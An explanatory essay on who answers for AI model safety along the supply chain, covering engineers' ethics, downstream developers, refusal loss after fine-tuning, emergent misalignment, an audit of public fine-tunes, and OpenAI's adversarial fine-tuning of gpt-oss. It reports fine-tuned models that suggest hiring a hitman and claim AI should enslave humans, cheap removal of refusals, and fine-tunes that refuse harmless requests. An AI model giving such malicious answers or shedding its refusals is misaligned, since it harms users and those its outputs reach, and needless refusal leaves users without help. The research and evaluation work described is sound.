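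Engineers gave more attention to bias and privacy than to other concerns, because scandals and laws had made them familiar and they could be handled as separate tasks. For example, a researcher on military AI wanted more discussion of bias in cyber weapons but was less concerned about whom his customers would target with them.

### Reputation, customers and licences

Commercial interests also restored some of the contact that modularity removed. One participant's company cancelled a contract after widespread reports that the customer was using his team's framework unethically, and he attributed the decision to the effect of bad publicity on profits. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, similarly describes reputational risk as a key motive for safety measures where regulation is unsettled. But this motive depends on customers' misuse becoming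 public.

Contact with users prompted changes earlier. The body-scanning team held exercises to imagine how someone might have a bad experience, scanned one another, and altered the design after trials. The participant credited the trust within his team, not anything the company had done.

The terms of a software release also matter. One company offered its framework both as open-source code and as a download that required an email address. The participant preferred the download because the company then knew who its users were and could write to them. An email address gives a supplier only limited contact with its users, but without one it will struggle to warn them about a fault.

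Sometimes a single engineer connected the work to a possible harm by looking closely. One woman inspected training videos from a prospective client and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the software would mark people as idle when they took a break. She may have been the only person to look at the videos. Her team avoided taking part by quietly giving the project low priority until the client withdrew, which left the client free to take the same plan to another supplier.

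### Three remedies and their costs

Widder and Nafus doubt that ethics checklists will achieve much, because engineers would have to foresee consequences along a chain they can neither see nor control. They propose three alternatives, which differ in how much modularity they keep.

Acting within the modules would disrupt companies least. Managers would spell out which questions belong to engineers and which to user research, sales or legal staff. A model card would accompany the model, and each company that handled it would add what it knew about the model's flaws, origins and uses. (Researchers have since proposed safety cards for fine-tuned models.) In the pharmacy example, the fine-tuner could record that its training examples covered only adult doses, and the pharmacy chain could add that parents ask about their children. Widder and Nafus expect companies to find this easy, since it doesn't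 challenge their beliefs about scale and the division of labour. But employees would still have no way to act on doubts they express only in private, people affected by the product would still have no say, and harms that fit into nobody's module would still be left to lawmakers.

Strengthening the interfaces means building more contact between companies where they trade with each other. Customers would routinely ask for model cards, whether people had consented to the use of their data, and whether the workers who labelled it were paid properly. Contracts could back up these questions. This approach comes closest to Suchman's partial translations, because each side would learn enough about the other's work to act on it.

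Suppliers could also make misuse harder without claiming to prevent it. One participant's team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn software that detects faces into software that identifies people. Customers could still train a model to do this, and Widder and Nafus accept that such obstacles will not stop everyone. They add that stronger interfaces do not guarantee that people who are harmed will be heard, and that ethics could remain a secondary concern. Some suppliers also have reasons to keep quiet about their ethics work. Widder and Nafus cite a study in which founders of AI start-ups hid theirs from investors.

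Rejecting modularity means shortening the chain as far as possible and building software for one setting together with the people in it. Widder and Nafus's example is a project with community health workers in North Carolina who wanted fairer access to vaccines for Black and Latino communities. The project took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones to produce a patient intake form. Widder and Nafus think this approach makes harm less likely, but it is slow and lacks a standard process, and venture capitalists will object that it does not scale. It is also unclear how far such a team could rely on standard tools made by others. General-purpose models make that problem much worse, because a health charity that spends two years on a form is still at the end of a long chain if the form calls a large language model.

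Widder and Nafus did not try out any of these remedies, so the benefits and costs are their own judgements.

### Downstream developers since 2022

All but one of the 27 participants were men, and people who agree to discuss ethics with a researcher may think about it more than their colleagues do. The sample size is typical, however. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners up to August 2025, and the interview studies among them averaged 27 participants. Many of the studies that reported gender and race also noted that white, Western men were overrepresented, so reading more of this research does not correct the bias.

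The study's date is a bigger limitation, because Widder and Nafus posted their paper two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of their participants could at least inspect the open-source code they worked with, whereas an application builder that buys API access to a closed model cannot examine its weights. Deng and colleagues say that most of the studies they reviewed concern older kinds of machine learning, and that it is unclear whether findings about documentation and accountability apply to general-purpose models.

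Some of the paperwork has gained status. According to Deng and colleagues, recent studies describe staff assigned to write safety documentation, and a few companies include this work in performance targets. But employees still report confusion about who is responsible for it and worry about box-ticking. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give preventing harm a lower priority than other AI development.

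*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who build software on pre-trained models. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 others, and classified 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures. At least 78% of survey respondents rated each type of failure as very or extremely important. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for failures, though some only tried a few random questions. Only five described looking into a model's background. While the translation engineer had left the problem to his client, eight of these interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to prevent failures. One said of Meta's models that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

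Survey respondents rated poor documentation and staff shortages as their most serious difficulties, both at 4.26 out of 5. Yet they ranked writing documentation among the precautions they took least often. A model card that each company adds to would meet a need, but it would depend on people who already put off writing documentation.

The same developers paid less attention to what happens after the hand-off. They rated irresponsible or unintended use, such as using uncertified software for medical purposes, as the least important concern, but Gao and colleagues found it in 30.9% of the incidents and deliberate misuse in 27.7%. Developers also said they tested for misuse less often than for faults in the model's behaviour. Collecting user feedback was the least common precaution in the survey, partly because many developers saw it as outside a software engineer's job.

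The ranking should not carry too much weight, since the scores ranged only from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5. The database also contains more safety-critical systems than the developers worked on, and may leave out many incidents. Still, the results fit what Widder and Nafus heard from engineers who regarded the users as somebody else's concern.

Suppliers, in turn, rely on their customers. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, interviewed 71 people in ten organisations that develop, deploy or use large language models. In their preliminary findings, developers trusted the organisations that bought their models to keep to the intended uses, and sometimes to add safeguards and train their staff. One person who used a model at work expected to take the blame for its mistakes, whatever the big companies had done. If a supplier like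 these sells to a developer like those Gao and colleagues interviewed, each may assume that the other has dealt with a danger. Neither study followed a single model from one company to the next, so neither can show how often this happens.

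## Fine-tuned models on public hubs: safety changes that nobody may have tested

A fine-tuner who relies on the base developer's safety training to handle harmful requests may have weakened that training by fine-tuning the model. People have published thousands of fine-tuned models on public hubs such as Hugging Face. Any tests a base developer runs before release are on the original weights, which fine-tuning changes.

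### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

A language model has no separate module for refusals, which depend on the same weights as its answers about medicines.

Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give a formula that amounts to this:

loss = −Σ log p(answer | question; θ + Δθ)

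Here θ is the original weights, Δθ is the change to them, p is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted answer, and the sum runs over the fine-tuner's examples. If every example is about medicines, the sum does not depend on how the model responds to someone planning a poisoning. Two changes that improve the answers about doses equally therefore get the same score, even if one of them also weakens the model's refusals.

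Qi and colleagues showed early on that this happens in practice. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Both models became less safe after training on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The effect was larger when the researchers removed the refusals on purpose, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API.

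Accidental losses are harder to notice because nobody is looking for them. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model into a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safety training, and takes no precautions of its own. The chatbot could then produce harmful content that has nothing to do with school. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of two newer models, though less than training on harmful data did.

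Qi and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may forget its earlier training, or training it to be as helpful as possible may make it more likely to comply with any request. A measurement in *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) fits forgetting better. The paper compares the direction in which a customer's data pushed the weights with the direction that would strengthen refusals, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). Harmless data scored 0.02 and entirely harmful data scored −0.16. In this experiment, harmless data did not push against the refusals, so any weakening of them would have been a side effect.

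*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes, more specifically, that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that steers a harmful request towards a refusal. This would also explain why refusals can be recovered after fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can also make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first reported this "emergent misalignment" in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment, in which they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

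The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and, for a user who was tired of their husband, a suggestion to consider a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

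The same training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. In their comparison, a model fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but was not broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model usually still refused. Someone who fine-tunes a model and retests only whether it refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

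Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, so a training file full of dangerous answers about doses might also spoil the medicines model's answers on other subjects, though a few honest mistakes probably would not. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. Most of the experiments used data that was at least partly machine-made.

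The effect may also be less common than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original researchers had chosen the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, asking each model to complete 240 unfinished sentences. Some loss of safety is normal after any fine-tuning (they cite a 6.51% rise in harmful responses from harmless data), so they counted only the difference between versions trained on insecure and secure code. GPT-4o again showed the effect. Only two of the 12 open models showed it in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one run.

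Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that early stopping would not be a simple fix. The two groups may disagree because they used different models and tests. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the competing explanations of emergent misalignment rest on different data, models and training set-ups, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

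If early stopping works, the fine-tuner controls the remedy, because it decides how long to train and can test the model along the way. Customers of a closed service may have less control. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to GPT-4o's intermediate versions, so they trained it with smaller weight updates, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment. In both cases, the fine-tuner has to know to look for the problem.

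### An audit of public fine-tunes

These experiments used data that researchers had chosen, often to cause trouble. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology studied models that people had published. They mainly aimed to develop a repair for fine-tuned models, but first they measured how far the models had moved from their base models.

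In January 2026, they took the four small text base models (1 to 2 billion parameters) with the most fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face and collected 2,688 models derived from them. A keyword search for terms related to fine-tuning and safety left 1,298 model cards. A language model then read each card and judged whether it documented the task, training method, dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures. It found the task in 1,067 cards and the method in 1,060, but the dataset in only 362 and safety-related intent or measures in 147, or about 11%.

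Even 147 overstates how many publishers were trying to keep their models safe. Some people deliberately remove refusals and publish the result, and Han and Takahashi's list of selected models records "refusal removal" as a safety note. A model whose card leaves out safety may still have been tested, but the next company to use it cannot tell.

Han and Takahashi then chose 14 models by hand from two families, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Two were the official versions trained to follow instructions, used for comparison. The other 12 covered a range of purposes. Only some had safety notes, and some had been made unsafe on purpose.

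The researchers used 15 public test sets with 12,538 prompts, reserving about 40% of them for the reported scores. The tests covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, needless refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. For harmful requests, the score was 100 minus the percentage of requests the model complied with, averaged over five test sets. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Every model received the same instructions, including one to refuse unsafe requests.

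On average, the Llama models scored 50.9 for safety, 4.9 points below Meta's official version, which scored 55.8. They also scored 4.8 points lower on cyberattacks and 9.5 points lower on general ability. The Qwen models scored 0.7 points higher than their official version on safety but 20.1 points lower on harmless requests, because they refused far more of them. A company that adopted one of these Qwen models might get a model that was no more dangerous than the official version but much less useful.

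The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows how many points each fine-tuned model gained or lost against its official version.

| Model | Purpose or training | Safety note on card | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama family* | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | Yes | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | No | −5.7 | −1.7 |
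| code-instruct | Programming | No | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Deliberate removal of refusals | Yes | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | Yes | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | No | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| *Qwen family* | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | No | −13.5 | −9.0 |
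| hh_harmful | Training on harmful examples | No | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Guardrail for other models | Yes | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using software tools | Yes | +18.5 | −29.7 |

A model's purpose and safety note do little to help predict the change in safety. The largest fall and the largest rise in safety both occurred in models with a safety note, and a model for programming contests lost far more safety than one trained on harmful examples. Han and Takahashi conclude that the information on a model card cannot replace testing.

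Part of the average fall in the Llama family may not come from fine-tuning. Meta publishes Llama-3.2-1B in two versions, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and one from after. Han and Takahashi used the later version as the baseline but counted the earlier one among their eight fine-tuned models. The earlier version scored 17.5 points lower than the baseline, and leaving it out reduces the average fall from 4.9 points to 3.1.

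Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct also seem to come from the earlier version. In the layer that the researchers measured, their weights differ from the later version's by 18.3%, exactly as the earlier version's do. Their makers probably started from a model that had never received Meta's full training in refusals. The other five models' weights differ from the later version's by less than 4%, and these models are on average less than one point below the official version. A company that downloads Aegis-SFT-DPO gets a less safe model whether the cause is the fine-tuning or the starting point, but the cause affects what its maker has to answer for. The mistake may have been the choice of starting point, which a test comparing the finished model with that starting point would not reveal.

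The scores are uncertain. Across about 276,000 judged answers, the three judges all agreed only 22.4% of the time, less often than three coin tosses would all match (25%). Such noise can hide real differences as well as create false ones, which may be why a model with its refusals deliberately removed appeared to lose only 1.9 points. Han and Takahashi treat the exact numbers only as indications of direction.

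The researchers also acknowledge a selection bias, because they chose from models with relatively good documentation. Their averages therefore describe the models they studied, not Hugging Face as a whole. Those averages could be too safe, since people who document their models may be more careful, or not safe enough, since the researchers included some unsafe models on purpose. They tested fewer large models. Four derived from an 8-billion-parameter Llama were on average slightly safer than the official version but worse on cyberattacks, and four from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen were slightly less safe. The study is good evidence that a model's safety can change a great deal without its model card showing it, but only weak evidence of how often this happens.

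The fine-tuners were well placed to find these changes, because they had both versions of the model and the test sets are public. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for such checks, calls the fine-tuning developer "the party best positioned to measure and repair the resulting drift". But others could have tested the models too. Han and Takahashi found the models through Hugging Face tags that name the base model, and Meta or Alibaba could do the same. A base developer can see public fine-tunes, so the accountability horizon hides only private ones.

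A company that downloads a fine-tuned model can also try to fix its faults. Han and Takahashi's repair is a small change to the weights, calculated once from the official version and added to any model in the same family without further training. It raised the safety of the Llama models by 8.5 points on average, to above that of the official version. But it made three of the eight worse overall, so they recommend testing a model with and without the repair before releasing it.

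### Fine-tuning on a provider's servers

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer supplies the data but the model stays with the provider. Yi and colleagues argue that this places the duty to ensure safety "squarely on the service provider". *SafeTune* assigns that duty to the fine-tuner, but it is meant for users who have a copy of the weights and can repair them. A customer of a hosted service can test the model only by sending it questions.

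A provider that offers fine-tuning through an API can examine the training data and, as OpenAI does, test the model before anyone uses it. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024), fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because customers can alter safety training without having the weights. That is true of what customers can create, but the provider can still withdraw the model.

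The provider can also change the training itself. At each step, Yi and colleagues' method calculates one adjustment that improves performance on the customer's task and another that preserves the original model's responses to harmful requests. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the first that works against the second, then applies both. They tested the method on a model learning to classify the sentiment of short texts, with harmful examples making up 10% of the customer's 1,000. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 51% of harmful prompts, compared with 3.9% under the new method. Accuracy on the customer's task hardly changed, and the provider needed to supply only 100 safety examples.

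A provider that only inspects the customer's data will miss some problems. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with sequences of numbers, which a filter for harmful text might well pass. They warn that the data may not contain every kind of harmful behaviour the provider wants to catch. Testing the finished model is more reliable, if the tests cover more than refusals.

The customer is still responsible for checking that the model suits its particular use. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so some customers may turn to open-weight models and would then no longer have a provider testing for harmful behaviour.

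### Safety cards and who would check them

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, propose a safety card for models without such a provider. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and about 75% of the cards contained safety information. This is much higher than Han and Takahashi's 11%, partly because popular models come more often from large companies. The keyword search Chae and colleagues used may also have raised the figure, since it included ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "availability". Many of the safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and did not describe any test.

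The first major part of the proposed card records the model's heritage. The publisher would name the exact base model and version, any other models merged into it, and any models that produced its training data or rated its answers. For Aegis-SFT-DPO, this would make clear which version of Llama its maker started from. The second part covers safety training, including whether the feedback came from people or another AI model.

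Another part covers test results. The publisher would report how the model responded to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play and conversations that escalate over several turns, along with the number of tests, the date and the judge. Tick boxes record whether the publisher compared the model with its base model and tested it for medical harm. The maker of the medicines model could tick the medical box without checking whether the model's doses were correct, so the pharmacy would still need its own test.

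A safety card would apply only to the version it describes. Anyone who fine-tunes the model and publishes the result "must update or replace" the card with new evaluations, and can refer to the old card but not copy it word for word. However, the recommended minimum after fine-tuning is only a spot-check of key safety scenarios. Numerical test results are optional because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more informative than its benchmark scores. Han and Takahashi's results suggest that users need both, since models with the same ancestor differed by 20 points or more.

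The proposal's weakest point is that publishers would fill in the cards themselves. Chae and colleagues accept that publishers have reasons to present their models favourably. They suggest outside audits, hub checks, and community tests, but all would be voluntary. The disclosure laws they discuss apply mainly to models trained with far more computing power than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

Hugging Face is the obvious candidate to check the cards, because every publisher on the site goes through it. It could refuse to list a model until its card names a base and reports a test, which software could easily check. Verifying the results would take much more work. Running Han and Takahashi's full set of prompts on the 2,688 models they collected would produce about 34 million answers to judge, and those models come from only four small bases. The hub could limit full tests to popular models and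 a random sample of the rest. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs remove models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. They do not propose a penalty for a false or outdated card, and without one a careless publisher would risk little.

Base developers could make the card a condition of their licences. Chae and colleagues have drafted a version of the Apache licence, a common open-source licence, that replaces the copyright notice with the model card. But 61.4% of the 500 models use permissive open-source licences, which leave little or no room for restrictions on use. A base developer would also have to find violations and enforce the licence, sometimes against an individual in another country, which Chae and colleagues admit is difficult.

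The application builder has the most immediate reason to check, since it will put its own name on the product. If the model card names the base model, the builder can run the same few hundred harmful requests through both models and compare the answers, without the fine-tuner's cooperation or the hub's permission. But most of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed did not mention looking into a model's background.

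## Releasing open weights: what the base developer can do before letting go

A base developer cannot monitor or recall a model after publishing its weights, so it has to deal with misuse before release by working out what strangers could turn the model into and deciding whether it can accept the worst outcome.

OpenAI had to make this judgement in August 2025, when it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could train away the models' refusals or train them to cause harm. Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on high-end Nvidia hardware, but anyone with a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can run it. An attacker therefore starts with most of the computation already done.

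### Attacking gpt-oss before its release

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal rates measure the model as released, whereas a determined attacker will alter it first. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it and then measured what it could do.

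They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in which OpenAI tracks the risk of severe harm. They left out the third, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was not close to a dangerous level and a little more training would not bring it there.

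OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to know whether a hostile fine-tuner could bring gpt-oss to the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, since withholding a model does little to protect people if attackers can already download an equally capable one.

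The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it remained as good at other tasks. They then trained it further in each area, giving it a web browser for biology and a computer terminal for hacking puzzles. They published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the altered models. They compared the altered models with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

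In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. It beat the human expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but on most tests at least one rival already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without the extra training.

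After the hacking training, the model's gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an entire attack, no model succeeded unaided. Most of the failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking as such. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release it.

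"Below o3" is less reassuring in biology than it sounds, because o3 was already close to the threshold. According to METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The assessment therefore depended heavily on the fourth, which tested whether a model could find errors in laboratory procedures.

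The comparison with other open models also changed while OpenAI was making it. At first the main rival was DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI's own follow-up tests found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. So part of the case for releasing the model came from what competitors had released in the meantime.

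If every developer reasons this way, open models could become dangerous through a series of releases that each look harmless compared with the last. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves, and recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as its risk relative to other models.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

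The review led OpenAI to correct its most important test, which covered laboratory procedures and had overestimated performance. OpenAI then ran all the models again. It also added training data aimed at this skill, which made the simulated attack stronger.

The reviewers had much less say over the decision to release the weights. METR explains that OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and that METR did not assess whether the release was a good idea. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI measured the model, but not what score would have stopped the release.

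METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication and had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change. In Bovens's terms, METR was a forum that could ask questions and publish a judgement that might embarrass OpenAI. But OpenAI had chosen the forum, limited the questions and approved the published text.

### What the test could not cover

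The weights of gpt-oss will remain available as attackers' methods improve. Wallace and colleagues gave the model only basic tools, and they cite other researchers who got better results by having AI agents divide up the work and track progress. Specialist hacking software might also have helped. The team's training dataset was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, the kind a serious attacker would most want to find.

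Repeated attempts can partly make up for a model's lack of skill. The researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many failures would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network, but they would matter much less to someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer.

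Some of the errors made gpt-oss look safer than it was, but at least one probably made it look more dangerous. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

The budget is harder to defend as a worst case, because some governments and companies could spend far more than a few million dollars. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider such actors, whether or not they meant any harm. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up means no harm, but a malicious user could download the retrained model, which OpenAI's test does not cover.

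Within its limits, a worst-case test can save work later. OpenAI afterwards fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models for classifying content. Because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data, it decided that the earlier worst-case results applied to these models too. That is reasonable, since a fine-tuner who is not trying to make a model dangerous should rarely make it more dangerous than one who is. The company behind the medicines model could not use this argument as easily, because its training examples come from a field close to biology.

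The argument also covers only what a model can do. A fine-tuned version may still lose its refusals by accident or give wrong doses.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. Refusal training teaches a model not to output dangerous information but doesn't remove that information, which is why Qi and colleagues could undo such training so cheaply. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to collect it and train the model on it. This makes filtering particularly attractive for open weights, where the developer can't be certain of any later safeguard.

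OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. To test the effect of this reduction, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the reduction. They trained away both models' refusals so that both would answer. The two scored about the same in biology, although the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

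This suggests that halving the data had little effect. The researchers also see a possible advantage, because an attacker might gain little by restoring biology data whose removal made so little difference. This helps only if the model was acceptably safe with the knowledge it still had. The evidence is also indirect, since the two models differed in other ways and the researchers did not try restoring the material. They list this among the study's limitations and say that adding the filtered documents back could increase the model's abilities further.

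Kyle O'Brien and colleagues make a stronger claim for filtering in a 2025 paper that Wallace and colleagues cite. Its title states that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight LLMs". The two positions are compatible, because halving the biology in the training data is very different from thoroughly removing the dangerous parts. But even after thorough filtering, a model that can search the web can look up some of what its developer left out. The altered gpt-oss owed much of its improvement in biology to its web browser.

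### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a more direct measurement when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's later exercises. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary programming.

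Moonshot then tested versions trained with and without the cuts. Each version received a short hint and the source code of a program, such as the Linux kernel, that had a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

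The cuts doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can follow a large program and predict how it will handle unusual input has much of the skill needed to hack that program. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned.

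Like OpenAI, Moonshot justified its release by comparing the model with others. It said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. According to Moonshot, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. The uncut K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than that, but the released version scores lower. The release therefore satisfies Moonshot's rule, but a person whose software is under attack will care more about the 81% than about how the model ranks against others.

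The company also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. This is a serious argument for releasing the weights, but it counts against the cuts to the model's ability to exploit flaws, which probably also make it worse at showing defenders which flaws matter.

All these figures come from Moonshot's own test. The British and American government AI institutes tested the hacking ability of the previous model, K3, in July 2026, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. The institutes and Moonshot used different tests, so their scores are not comparable. But Moonshot's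 results suggest that the institutes' reassuring assessment of K3 was a poor guide to the model that replaced it three months later.

Moonshot's with-and-without comparison is still useful, and other developers could copy it, but it does not show how well the cuts would survive fine-tuning. A hostile fine-tuner could train K3.1 Pro on security tasks again, and the two scores do not indicate how much effort recovering the missing 9.5 points would take. Measuring that effort would require the kind of attack that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss, starting from the filtered model.

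Moonshot also released the model in stages, offering K3.1 Pro through its apps and API first and promising the weights by 4 November, up to 12 days later. During such a delay, a developer can watch how people use the model and postpone releasing the weights if something goes wrong. Twelve days is a short time to find problems, but waiting that long has little downside.

### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) invites customers to run the model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. It compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks covering programming, science and professional work, and reports that Ergo takes 14.3 minutes and costs $1.41 per task on one of them. None of the benchmarks measures refusals, hacking ability or help with biological threats.

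Amazon may still have tested Ergo for safety, since companies often report such testing separately. But a customer using this comparison to choose between open models would learn Ergo's running cost to the cent without learning what someone could modify it to do. Because Amazon expects people to alter the model, the most useful evidence would be a worst-case test like the one for gpt-oss.

### Whether the base developer is the right tester

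The gpt-oss case supports the view that testing for severe misuse belongs with the base developer. OpenAI used its best training methods, unpublished specialist data and a version of o3 without refusals, none of which an ordinary fine-tuner has. It could also have changed or withheld the model if the result had been bad. One test before release can serve thousands of later versions, while asking every fine-tuner to repeat it would be expensive and would teach many more people how to make a model dangerous.

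The usual reply is that a base developer cannot know how people will use its model. OpenAI makes this point about gpt-oss, whose model card says that some businesses will need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. The card also reports that the larger model scored close to o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, but says the models are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Those scores would have given the fine-tuner in the pharmacy example a good reason to start from gpt-oss, but the doses would still have needed checking.

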